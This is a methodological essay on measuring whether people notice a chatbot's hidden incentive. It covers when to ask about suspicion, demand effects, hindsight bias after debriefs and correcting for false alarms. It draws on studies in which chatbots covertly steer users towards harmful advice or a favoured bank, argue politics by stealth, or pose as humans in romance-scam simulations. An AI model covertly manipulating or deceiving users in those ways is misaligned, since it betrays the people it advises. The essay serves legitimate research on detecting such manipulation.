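Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, put most of these principles into practice. Their 1,035 British and American participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful to the person or good for them. In the other two it had none. The session went like this:

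1. Participants picked a topic and answered distractor questions, which were meant to reduce priming and the pressure to give the expected answer. They also filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values and life goals.
2. They rated their belief in a statement related to the topic, and their confidence in that belief, from 0 to 100.
3. They exchanged 5 to 10 messages each way with the model.
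4. They rated the same belief and their confidence again.
5. They evaluated the model, through open reflections and seven-point ratings.
6. They learned what the hidden incentive was, judged whether it was morally wrong, and received a full debrief.

Participants gave their second belief rating before they saw any question about motives, so those questions can't have affected it. They also answered the motive questions before they learned the truth, and a later section explains why that matters.

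The first belief rating is more of a problem, because Shen and colleagues wrote each statement around the hidden incentive. A person asking about mental health apps might rate the claim that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices, and then talk to a model that kept recommending paid tools. The distractor questions couldn't hide this strong clue to the incentive, because they came at the start of the study and the rating came just before the conversation.

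Political scientists have tested whether asking for an opinion before an experiment biases the measured change in that opinion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) describe an influential earlier study that found no such bias. They followed it up with six classic experiments and 13,163 people, and stated their conclusion in their title, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. But even if an opening question doesn't bias the opinion change, it could still make people warier of the chatbot. The two conditions without a hidden incentive help control for this a little, since those people saw the same kinds of statement, but the statement is a much better clue when the model then keeps returning to its subject.

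Earlier questions in step 5 can also affect later answers. The paper's appendix first lists an open reflection on whether the person's view had shifted and what had influenced it. Somebody who had just moved a slider from 40 to 60 would still have that change in mind. The ratings follow, including whether the model had good intentions and whether it was trying to push the person towards a harmful decision, or a beneficial one. The last question asks how manipulative the model was, which it defines as having "a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards". Anyone who answered in that order had already considered two kinds of pushing before reading about a hidden incentive. The open reflection is therefore the best evidence of what people thought unprompted, though it asks about influence and doesn't mention motives.

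### When people have several conversations

When people have several conversations, a question asked after one can affect the next. For this reason, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not ask participants whether their partner was human. In the first three of its four studies, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, or about four each. Someone who had answered that question once would probably have spent the next conversation looking for signs of a machine.

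The precaution was only partial, because after their conversations people rated how human-like their partner seemed, which hinted that it might not be human. The researchers also measured whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. In the fourth study, each person had only one conversation, so a direct question at the end could not have affected a later one.

Some evidence suggests that a single question can make people warier. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment with trap questions, which look ordinary but contain an instruction to ignore the obvious answer. People who had passed one spent longer on later reasoning problems and answered them more carefully. They had learned that questions in this study might not be what they seemed. Maya would likewise learn from a question about hidden goals that chatbots might not be what they seem.

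One way round this is to ask only after the last conversation, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) did with 24 people who argued with a chatbot four times in virtual reality. They gave ratings after every conversation, but were interviewed only at the end about what strategies they had noticed and whether they thought the chatbot was using non-verbal information. Before the third conversation, the experimenter had told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, so anything they said in the interview about the first two conversations was said with that knowledge, in hindsight.

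If researchers wait to ask, Maya also has to remember four conversations separately, and people who drop out before then never answer. When people can return as often as they like, researchers may not know which conversation is the last.

The alternative is to ask a random subset of people after each conversation. Suppose 1,000 people each have four conversations. The researchers ask a random 250 after the first, another 250 after the second, and so on, with nobody answering twice. Of the 4,000 conversations, 2,500 take place before the person has seen the question, so the question can't affect the persuasion results from these. The other 1,500 let the researchers test whether the question changed anything, for example by comparing the second conversations of people who had already answered with those of people who hadn't.

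This design makes each estimate less precise. If 30% report suspicion, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 250 people, compared with 3 for the full 1,000. The loss of precision seems well worth accepting, since researchers can also see whether suspicion grows as people get used to the chatbot, which they couldn't do by asking everyone at the end.

### Asking during the conversation

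Asking during the chat could catch a passing doubt that a participant would have forgotten by the time they reached the questionnaire. The simplest method is a button for flagging suspicious replies, like the one in *AI Watchdog*. Participants could also keep a running rating, such as on a trust slider beside the chat, or type whatever is on their mind when prompted every few messages.

A button that participants can press during the conversation interrupts them least, but researchers have to explain what it is for. "Press this if the chatbot seems manipulative" makes participants suspicious before the first message. "Press this if anything seems odd" is better, though some participants will also press it for spelling mistakes. Even a few presses are informative because each has a timestamp, so researchers can look up what the chatbot had just written. The absence of a press is harder to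 interpret, since a participant may have been suspicious but too busy reading to press the button.

A running rating has the advantage of being present from the start. Hauser and colleagues argue that a continuous recording is less disruptive than a new question because it doesn't single out any moment, and people may stop noticing it. But they mean recordings such as video and heart rate, which need no effort from the participant. Maya would have to keep adjusting a slider, and each time she would have to think about how much she trusts the chatbot.

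Asking people to type their thoughts during the conversation gives the richest answers and needn't mention motives, but it interrupts the conversation, and the pause may itself affect their responses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little opportunity to evaluate its claims or think of counterarguments. Pausing to type their thoughts gives people that opportunity. Limiting the AI to a human debater's speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, but the paper attributes this mainly to the AI making fewer factual claims, so the result doesn't show what a pause alone would do.

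Evidence from other fields suggests that reporting a feeling can change it. Hauser and colleagues cite experiments in which rating their own anger changed people's cardiovascular response to a provocation, and in which naming the emotion on a face reduced activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The best evidence from hidden-goal conversations comes from Smith and colleagues, who greatly reduced the chatbot's effect by labeling its manipulative replies. A probe is weaker than a label because it doesn't tell Maya that anything is wrong, but it also draws her attention to possible manipulation. Until somebody has compared conversations with and without a given probe, it is safer to assume that the probe alters them.

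Researchers can find out when suspicion sets in, without the question affecting the rest of the conversation, by ending the chat early for some participants. For example, 50 people could stop after the second message, 50 after the fourth and 50 after the sixth, and all of them would then answer the suspicion question. These have to be extra participants, because their choices aren't comparable with those of people who finished the conversation.

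The transcript also provides evidence of suspicion. If Maya types "Do you get paid if I choose Northbank?", she has reported a suspicion unprompted, at the moment she had it. Such remarks are worth counting in both arms, although the count will miss many suspicious people because most probably won't confront a chatbot.

### Weeks later

A delayed question can't affect anything in the original session, and it can show whether suspicion lasts. But it is a poor way to find out what people thought at the time. Hauser and colleagues note that people tend to believe they have always felt the way they feel now, so a customer who has since fallen out with Northbank may remember distrusting the chatbot from the start.

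Dropout is the other difficulty. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recontacted participants in September 2026 to measure their attitudes and donations. Of the 4,055 people from the first three studies, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. That is a good return rate, but a follow-up question about suspicion would underestimate it if the people who had felt tricked were the least willing to come back.

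When exposure is long, there may be no single good moment to ask. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

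The abstract reports these effects on attitudes but not whether users noticed the covert arguments or were asked about them. Knowing this would help explain why the stealth chatbot achieved so little. The policy may have rarely come up, gentle arguments may not work, or users may have noticed the arguments and ignored them. Only the last explanation would mean that suspicion protected users.

Asking about suspicion every week would have prompted participants to look for hidden motives, so the experiment would no longer have tested stealth. Asking only at the end would have relied on their memory of eight weeks of chats, most of them presumably about something else. A compromise would be to take a random tenth of each group after two weeks and another tenth after five, measure their attitudes, ask what they had noticed, and then end their participation. If the three groups were equal in size,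 each sample would contain about 105 people per group, enough to estimate a 30% suspicion rate to within about 9 percentage points. The remaining 80% would reach the eighth week without having seen the question and could answer it after their final attitude rating.

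## Does asking about hidden motives create suspicion?

If Maya chooses a bank before she sees the suspicion question, the question can't affect her choice, but it can still affect her answer. It may give her an idea she hadn't considered, such as that a chatbot might be working for a bank. It may also lead her to answer "yes" because she thinks the researchers expect it.

These two problems need different remedies, even though both produce the same "yes" in the data. Urging Maya to be honest might change her answer if she is trying to please the researchers, but it won't if the question gave her the idea, because then she sincerely believes her answer.

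### How seldom people bring up deception

The best evidence that asking about honesty can make people think about it comes from research on lie detection. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) describes an early experiment by Clare and Levine in which people watched recorded interviews and wrote down their thoughts either before or after answering a direct question about whether the speaker was honest. Those who wrote first mentioned honesty or deception for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93% for those who answered the question first.

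In a second experiment, participants interviewed someone face to face and gave their answers aloud. The figures were lower, at under 1% and 8.46%, but the pattern was the same. Both experiments were small, with 72 and 68 people.

The coders counted any mention of honesty, including remarks that the speaker seemed truthful. So the direct question got people thinking about honesty, but it didn't necessarily make them doubt anyone. Some of the extra mentions may also have been thoughts that people had during the interview and reported only because the question showed that the researchers were interested.

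Clare then ran a larger experiment, in which 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview. They listed their thoughts and filled in a scale about whether they had considered the applicant's honesty. Among students who were not told to watch for lies, those who wrote their list before filling in the scale mentioned honesty only 0.42 times on average, in lists of about seven thoughts. But all the students who were not told to watch for lies averaged 5.26 out of 7 on the scale, which suggests that most of them had thought about honesty.

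The two results are hard to reconcile. The lists probably missed some thoughts, and the scale probably led students to claim thoughts they hadn't had, because considering whether an applicant is honest sounds like what an attentive viewer would do. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.33 across all 186 students. A study of chatbots could report that nearly everyone or hardly anyone had wondered about the AI's motives, depending on which measure it used.

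Asking people about hidden motives can make them suspicious. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls this effect "methodology-induced priming". It fits Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what they hear unless something, such as a questionnaire, triggers doubt. Levine's favourite example of this passive belief is that participants almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as another participant.

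Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore tested the theory with online videos. Each person watched one of six clips, including lectures, political speeches and an absurd spoof of an investigative report, and then listed their thoughts. An automated search for words related to deception found little sign of disbelief except in response to the spoof. The search may have missed some suspicion, because a remark like "he kept bringing it back to his own product" expresses it without using any of those words.

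Truth-default theory is about how people respond to other people, and some people may be warier of software. But unprompted suspicion of honest chatbots seems rare too. When Sabour and colleagues asked for overall impressions, only one of the 79 people who had used the neutral AI mentioned influence.

### Giving researchers the answer they want

Some participants try to help the researcher. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), an accomplice told 100 participants the experiment's supposed hypothesis before they began. They tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, although this depended on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter.

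Participants who want to help the researchers may not know which answer to a suspicion question would do so. One participant might think the researchers hope people can catch a biased chatbot, and so answer "yes". Another might think the researchers hope their trick worked, and so answer "no".

Economists and political scientists have measured demand effects by telling random groups of participants what the researchers hoped to find, and the effects were often small. In standard economic tasks, a mild hint typically changed people's behaviour by a small fraction of a standard deviation, although asking them outright to do the researcher a favour changed it more. In survey experiments on politics, even paying people to confirm the hypothesis didn't reliably make them do it.

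An effect that small wouldn't ruin a suspicion question. If 25% of people would otherwise say "yes", increasing everyone's underlying suspicion by an eighth of a standard deviation would raise that to about 29%, assuming suspicion follows a bell curve.

But there are good reasons to expect suspicion questions to be more vulnerable, mainly that the question itself is evidence. If Maya is deciding how much money to share with a stranger, she doesn't learn how generous she wants to be by finding out that the researchers expect generosity. If they ask her whether a chatbot has hidden goals, however, she has some reason to think it does, because researchers are more likely to ask that when it does.

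Suppose a participant initially sees a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden goal. She assumes that researchers always ask about hidden goals when there is one, and a third of the time when there isn't. Reading the question should then raise her estimate to 25%. This inference is correct and doesn't require any wish to please the researchers, so evidence that people seldom go out of their way to do so is only partly reassuring.

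Maya's impression of the chatbot is also less settled than most people's political views, and she can tick "yes" without losing any money, unlike someone who gives money away in an economic game.

The political experiments also tested whether hints changed the gap between groups. A hint can inflate the detection rate, which people often quote, without changing that gap.

Participants in the demand studies were told the hypothesis explicitly, while a suspicion question only implies one. Lie detection research still suggests that asking can matter a lot. In Clare's larger experiment, answering the scale first raised the number of thoughts about honesty by about half a standard deviation. That effect is large enough to take seriously, although the comparison is loose because participants were listing thoughts, not making accusations.

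### Reasons to say nothing

Other pressures, such as politeness, lower the number of people who report suspicion. Maya can't say the chatbot had a hidden goal without suggesting that the researchers misled her, which is awkward if they have been pleasant and are paying her.

If she suspected the chatbot but picked Northbank anyway, she may also hide her suspicion to avoid looking foolish. Conversely, someone who missed the sales pitch but thinks everyone else spotted it may claim, out of embarrassment, to have spotted it too.

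Money can also affect people's answers. Participants on sites such as Prolific are used to researchers screening them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 56 people had to leave before the experiment because their answer to an opening question was incoherent, and another 53 because they failed two attention checks. Nobody had to leave for being suspicious, but Maya doesn't know which answers could get her excluded. Her worry has some basis, because in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, the researchers dropped the data of all 13 people who suspected that the "AI" was human.

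Students who have considered such situations give similar reasons for keeping quiet. They worry about ruining the study, losing their payment or course credit, getting someone into trouble and looking foolish.

These pressures can be strong. In several psychology experiments, an accomplice told participants about the trick in advance, and the researchers later asked whether they had heard anything about the study. Few admitted that they had, and in some experiments nobody did. *The good-subject effect* likewise concludes that questions about suspicion may fail to reveal what participants knew or suspected. But the participants in those experiments may have been protecting the person who told them. Maya has no one to protect, so she would probably be more forthcoming.

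To encourage people to report suspicion, researchers can tell them that their answers won't affect their pay, let them answer on a computer instead of to an interviewer, or offer a reward for working out the purpose of the study. Using a computer and offering a reward seem to help a little. But a reward also encourages people who noticed nothing to guess, so it can add false reports while reducing the number of missing ones.

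### Warnings before a conversation and questions after it

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* offers some evidence of what happens when people learn about a chatbot's motive in advance. Its 1,500 participants each discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. One group saw the chatbot's instructions, another saw only a label saying that they were talking to an AI, and a control group saw no notice.

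Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements on seven-point scales. Persuasion knowledge was the average rating of three statements, including "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy". A single statement, "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me", measured perceived manipulation.

| People who saw the instructions, compared with | Persuasion knowledge | Perceived manipulation |
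|---|---|---|
| People who saw only the AI label | +0.71 | +0.62 |
| People who saw no notice | +0.57 | +0.66 |

These figures don't measure how much suspicion a question creates, because a question asked after the conversation can only change how people describe it. The instructions appeared before the conversation, stated the chatbot's goal as a fact, and came with a banner that stayed on screen throughout, so people could read every message differently and argue back. In their own messages, 15.5% of those who had seen the instructions openly disagreed with the chatbot, with phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group. The people who had seen the instructions also wrote slightly more messages (3.4 against 3.0), but that difference is too small to explain the doubling.

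The control group's ratings are harder to interpret. They averaged about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, above the midpoint, even though the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal. Participants may well have noticed the goal, since the study presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign for the policy. But reading the statements may also have made some of them suspect it. All three groups talked to the persuasive chatbot and rated the same statements, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

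A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing anything about that particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before a political conversation, some participants read a short general warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings cut the AI's persuasive effect by 48%.

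In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the AI would argue. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Both estimates are imprecise, so the specific warning could be noticeably more or less effective than the general one. Still, the general warning contained little more than the idea Maya would get from a question about hidden motives, which is another reason to leave such questions until the end.

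Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI. A rating of general trust would therefore be a poor way to check whether a question had made people warier of the chatbot they had just used.

### Remembering things that never happened

People can also answer a plain factual question wrongly. At the end of the study in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, participants said whether they had seen a label before the chat. In the control group, 150 of 509 people (29.5%) reported seeing an AI label, although they hadn't been shown one. By contrast, 1.4% of those shown just the AI label reported seeing a notice about the chatbot's intent.

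Plausibility probably explains the difference. Almost everyone in the control group knew they had talked to an AI, and AI labels are common, so it was easy to believe there had been a label. But hardly anyone expects to see a chatbot's secret instructions.

People may judge motives in the same way that they form false memories of a label, although a suspicion isn't a memory. If Maya can't remember whether the chatbot favoured Northbank, she may answer "yes" because that seems like something a chatbot would do. She would probably be less willing to agree with something odder, such as that it wanted her to open an account in a false name. False alarms are therefore likely to be more common when the questionnaire asks about an ordinary hidden goal, like selling something.

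### Asking about something else

An oblique question is about a related topic, so it doesn't suggest a motive. For example, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked participants how the system worked. The "bot" that helped each participant plan a trip was really one of five hired customer-support workers.

Two coders read the answers separately and identified the same 13 people as suspecting that a human was involved. In most cases, a typo or a slow reply from the worker had made them suspicious. One person was "like 90% sure it's not a bot" but still offered machine learning as a possible explanation.

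The paper gives the rate as 10.4%, which is 13 divided by 125, the number of participants its power analysis called for. However, 153 people seem to have taken part before the researchers excluded anyone, which would make the rate 8.5%.

No group talked to real software, so we don't know how many people would have suspected a human anyway. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* offers a rough comparison. When asked whom they had talked with, 98% of its control group said an AI chatbot, so at most about 2% wrongly said "a human". But that was in 2026, and chatbots were much worse in 2020, when a fluent conversation alone could have seemed suspicious.

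After a conversation in which the chatbot had a hidden goal, an indirect question might be "How do you think the chatbot decided what to tell you about each bank?" If Maya suspected a commercial arrangement, she can mention it in her answer. Otherwise, she can write about websites or training data without learning what the researchers are interested in.

She could still leave a suspicion out, so the result is best read as a lower limit. Researchers can ask a direct question afterwards.

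### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose people are asked directly whether a chatbot had a hidden motive, and "yes" is the answer from 40% of those it tried to steer and 25% of those it didn't. Some of the 40% noticed nothing and would also have said "yes" about an honest chatbot.

To estimate how many people noticed, let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *K* the share of the steered arm who noticed. Assume that everyone who noticed says "yes", and that the rest say "yes" as often as people in the unsteered arm. Then:

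d = K + f × (1 − K)

Rearranging gives:

K = (d − f) / (1 − f) = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

In the steered arm, 40 of the 200 people (20%) noticed the AI's hidden goal. Of the 160 who didn't, a quarter, or another 40, still said "yes" when asked if it had one. So only half of the 80 people who reported a hidden goal had noticed it.

The answer is 20%, not the 15-percentage-point gap, because some people who noticed the steering would have said "yes" even after talking to an honest chatbot. They are a quarter of the 40 who noticed, or 10 people. Steering changed the answers of the other 30, who make up the 15-point gap.

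The estimate is less precise than either of the two rates it is calculated from. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that everyone who noticed says so, which is doubtful given the pressures to keep quiet. If only a share *a* of them say "yes", the denominator becomes *a* − *f*, and the estimate rises quickly as *a* falls.

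| Share of people who noticed and say "yes" | Estimated share who noticed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 60% | 43% |

Nothing in the "yes" and "no" answers shows which row is right. The 20% is therefore a low estimate if people are holding back.

The other assumption is that people who didn't notice the steering give false alarms at the same rate in both arms. This fails if the two chatbots differ in ways unrelated to the hidden goal. If the steering chatbot were more charming and only 15% of the people who noticed nothing said "yes", the estimate would be 29%. If it were more irritating and 35% of them said "yes", the estimate would be 8%. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the chatbots' tone, reply length and willingness to make recommendations, but a perfect match is hard to achieve.

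In an extreme case, the steering chatbot is so pleasant that people suspect it less than the honest one. The formula then gives a negative number, which can't be a share of people. Rounding it up to zero would hide that an assumption had failed or that the samples were too small.

The formula also treats noticing as all or nothing, so it can miss degrees of suspicion. *Uncertain veracity judgments* (Zloteanu, 2023) measured these as percentages. In the experiment, 210 people watched 20 short videos of someone describing a holiday, and in half of the videos the speaker was lying. Participants rated either how likely it was that the speaker was lying or how sure they were of it. The wording made no clear difference.

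If an answer above 50% counts as "lie", people caught 40.1% of the lies. They correctly judged 60.4% of the true stories, so up to 39.6% of those were false alarms. Correcting for false alarms gives about 1%, or slightly more if some of the errors were answers of exactly 50%, which Zloteanu counted as wrong. This figure understates what people noticed. Their average ratings were 45% for lies and 38% for true stories, a difference far too large to be chance, but what they noticed seldom pushed their ratings above 50%.

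Even when all its assumptions hold, the correction gives only the number of people who noticed, so researchers still can't identify which 40 of the 80 people who said "yes" had noticed. Comparing the choices of everyone who said "yes" with those of everyone who said "no" would therefore mix people who noticed with people who didn't, and could easily hide any protection that noticing gave.

### What an unsteered arm can't remove

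A question can also help people notice steering they had missed. Suppose Maya suspects nothing until she reads the question. She then remembers that the chatbot brought up the other bank's fees twice, and correctly answers "yes". Participants in the unsteered arm who think back over their conversations find less to be suspicious of.

Maya's "yes" therefore adds to the gap between the arms, and the correction counts her as having noticed. Comparing against the unsteered arm removes suspicion that the question created without any evidence, but not suspicion that it created by prompting people to reconsider real evidence.

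The order experiments on lie detection suggest a way to estimate the size of this effect. Researchers could give a random half of each arm an open question before the direct one, and the other half the same open question after it. Imagine that they got these results:

| Share who mention a hidden motive in the open question | Steered arm | Unsteered arm |
|---|---|---|
| Open question first | 10% | 1% |
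| Direct question first | 28% | 9% |
| Increase | 18 points | 8 points |

The 8-point increase in the unsteered arm comes from the question alone, since there was no hidden motive to find. The increase in the steered arm is 10 points larger. Some of those extra people probably worked out the motive only when the direct question made them look back. Others may have suspected it during the conversation but not thought it worth mentioning until they saw that the researchers were interested.

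## What happens to the answers once people learn the truth?

A suspicion question gives participants only a hint that the chatbot may have had a hidden goal. In the debrief, the researchers tell them what the goal was. Any answers they give after that mix what they thought during the chat with what they have just learned, and they may not be able to separate the two themselves.

Suppose a participant reads that the chatbot had instructions to favour one bank, Northbank, over another. The chatbot's second mention of the other bank's fees seemed innocent at first, because fees matter to anyone choosing a savings account. Now it looks like part of a sales pitch, and so does the praise for Northbank's app. If the researchers then ask whether she had been suspicious, she correctly remembers noticing the fees, but she may also remember wondering why the chatbot brought them up, even if she didn't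 wonder at the time.

Retrospective reinterpretation distorts the answers when, as here, a person mistakes the new reading for what she thought at the time.

### Why the new reading feels old

Most of the evidence comes from research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. The other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra final sentence that presented one of the endings as true.

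Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, even though most of the endings were false.

The students also rated how relevant each detail was to the outcome. One detail was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won. Learning the truth could likewise make the sentence about the fees in Maya's chat seem more important.

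There is also direct evidence that people misremember their own earlier views. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates two weeks to six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

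Learning an outcome can change the details people remember, as well as how probable they think the outcome was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, review an experiment in which people read about a date, and some of them learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the evening in ways that fitted the ending. Roese and Vohs explain that new information strengthens memories compatible with it, while the rest stay inactive. They also find that the bias is stronger when the outcome makes a good story, and a debrief provides one by giving people a culprit and a motive.

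The classic experiments haven't always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations). Hundreds of other papers also support hindsight bias, so the failures are more reason to doubt its size in any particular setting than its existence. We can't assume that a debrief shifts reports of suspicion by 10.8 points.

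Suspicion may have its own effect on the answers. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes how people often attribute behaviour to someone's character when the situation fully explains it. In experiments, people who suspected an ulterior motive were less prone to this bias. They thought harder about possible causes and withheld judgement, but readily made one if they then learned something that made the other explanations less plausible.

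A debrief removes uncertainty about the AI's motives. Suppose Maya wondered whether the chatbot was being thorough or working on commission. Once the researchers tell her which it was, she may report that she was sure during the conversation. Her answer will then leave out the uncertainty that made her state of mind suspicion.

### Twenty out of 22

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 people chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a trained member of staff, and the other was an AI agent instructed to pass as human. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

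Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% agreed to try an app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human. Some people had doubts, usually because the AI knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. One wrote afterwards, "At some point I suspected for a moment he might be AI".

At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about trust and connection. They then learned that one of their partners had been an AI and answered "Who do you think the AI was?" by choosing between the two names. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly.

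Gressel and colleagues call this apparently paradoxical and suggest that hindsight bias explains it. Once participants knew that an AI was involved, they probably reinterpreted oddities that they had overlooked or explained away. That may well have happened, but a simpler explanation is that choosing which of two partners is the AI is much easier than suspecting one without being prompted.

To say during the week that a new friend might be a machine, a participant would have had to think of the possibility, judge it likely enough to take seriously, and risk insulting the friend. After the disclosure, she only had to decide which of two people seemed more like a machine. Random guessing would get about 11 out of 22 right and would match or beat the participants' 20 only about 6 times in 100,000, so they clearly had some basis for their answers, though it needn't have been suspicion.

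A simple model shows how much results on the two tasks can differ. Suppose that how machine-like partners seem follows one bell curve for humans and another of equal width for the AI, with the AI's curve further towards the machine-like end. A score of 20 out of 22 would imply that the curves are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Now suppose that people make an unprompted accusation only when a partner seems more machine-like than 999 in 1,000 humans would. They would then accuse the AI only about 11% of the time.

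So the same impressions could produce 91% correct choices and 11% spontaneous accusations with no change in memory. If people were less cautious, and would wrongly accuse one human in 50, the rate of spontaneous accusations would be about 43%. The true threshold for making an accusation is unknown, but most people are presumably reluctant to accuse a friendly stranger of being an AI.

The wording of the disclosure may have made the choice even easier, because it described the AI as "designed to build trust" and mentioned romance scams. Participants had sent around 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it for being attentive. Someone who had never noticed anything mechanical could have identified the AI by asking which partner had tried harder to be liked.

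Hindsight bias would show more clearly in a different item. After telling people which partner was the AI, Gressel and colleagues asked them to rate the statement "I was convinced that [the partner] was a human". To rate it, people have to recall a past belief, and hindsight distorts such memories. "Who do you think the AI was?" requires only a present judgement, so answering it correctly isn't a bias.

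Researchers could separate the explanations by giving some participants two human partners, telling them that one was an AI, and asking which one and why. If these participants also described robotic turns of phrase and suspiciously quick replies, they would be reading the signs into ordinary messages, much as Fischhoff's students found support for battle outcomes that never happened. The researchers would need a second debrief to correct the false disclosure.

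For hidden-goal conversations, reporting a figure like 20 out of 22 as a detection rate would be misleading, because it measures how well people can identify a deceiver after learning that there was one. Someone using a chatbot at home is rarely told that.

### The same five ratings, before and after

Smith and colleagues collected answers before and after participants learned the truth, so their experiment shows how much learning it can change the answers. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that steered them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, an interface began labelling the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives after its third reply. The other 250 saw no warnings.

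Participants first rerated the belief that the chatbot had tried to change, from 0 to 100, along with their confidence. They then explained in their own words whether their opinion had changed. Next, they rated the chatbot's intentions and character, then whether its advice was accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful, and whether they planned to act on it. The last question for everyone before the reveal was an open one about what the chatbot had been trying to achieve.

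The warned group also answered questions about whether the labels had changed how they replied. The researchers then told all participants that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics on purpose and revealed its hidden incentive. They immediately rated the advice on the same five items again. Finally, participants said how much the news had changed their opinion, judged whether the incentive was morally wrong, rated AI assistants in general and read a full debrief.

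| Advice rating, out of 7 | No warnings: before the reveal | No warnings: after | Warnings: before the reveal | Warnings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People rated the same advice worse on every measure the second time. Ratings of accuracy, well-roundedness and bias worsened significantly more among people who had received no warnings. For helpfulness and plans to act on the advice, the difference between the groups was too small to be conclusive.

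That pattern makes sense if the warned group already knew most of what the researchers revealed. Their bias rating rose by only 0.30 points, compared with 0.98 in the unwarned group. The latter rise is nearly four-fifths of the 1.25-point gap that the warnings had produced. If researchers asked about bias only after the debrief, unwarned people could therefore appear almost as alert as people who had seen every trick labelled.

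Other things may have contributed to the difference, though. The warned group's ratings had less room to rise, since 5.55 is already close to the top of the scale. Participants may also have felt they ought to change their answers, because being asked the same question again right after learning of a deception suggests that a different answer is expected. No group rated the advice twice without a reveal in between, so the size of that demand effect is unknown.

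Some people, by contrast, may have been reluctant to change their answers because they didn't want to contradict what they had said minutes earlier. That could help explain why the unwarned group still rated the advice more highly than the warned group did, even though both now knew the truth. Another possibility is that learning about a trick while it is happening leaves a stronger impression than hearing about it later.

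Learning the truth may also change what people say about advice more than what they do with it. Of the five ratings, plans to act changed least in the unwarned group. In the persuasion conditions of Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after the debrief.

The reveal probably lowered trust in AI assistants in general, not just in this chatbot. Agreement that AI assistants are generally honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 at the end in the unwarned group, and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the warned group. The conversation itself may have caused part of the drop, but the two effects can't be separated because nobody answered these items between the chat and the reveal. A researcher who wants to know whether trusting people are easier to steer should therefore measure trust at the start.

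None of the five ratings is directly about a hidden motive. The open question about the assistant's aim comes much closer, and everyone answered it before the reveal, so the answers can't reflect anything people learned from the reveal. Smith and colleagues did not code these answers into a detection rate, but the answers would be well worth coding, since researchers could also use them to check what people claimed later.

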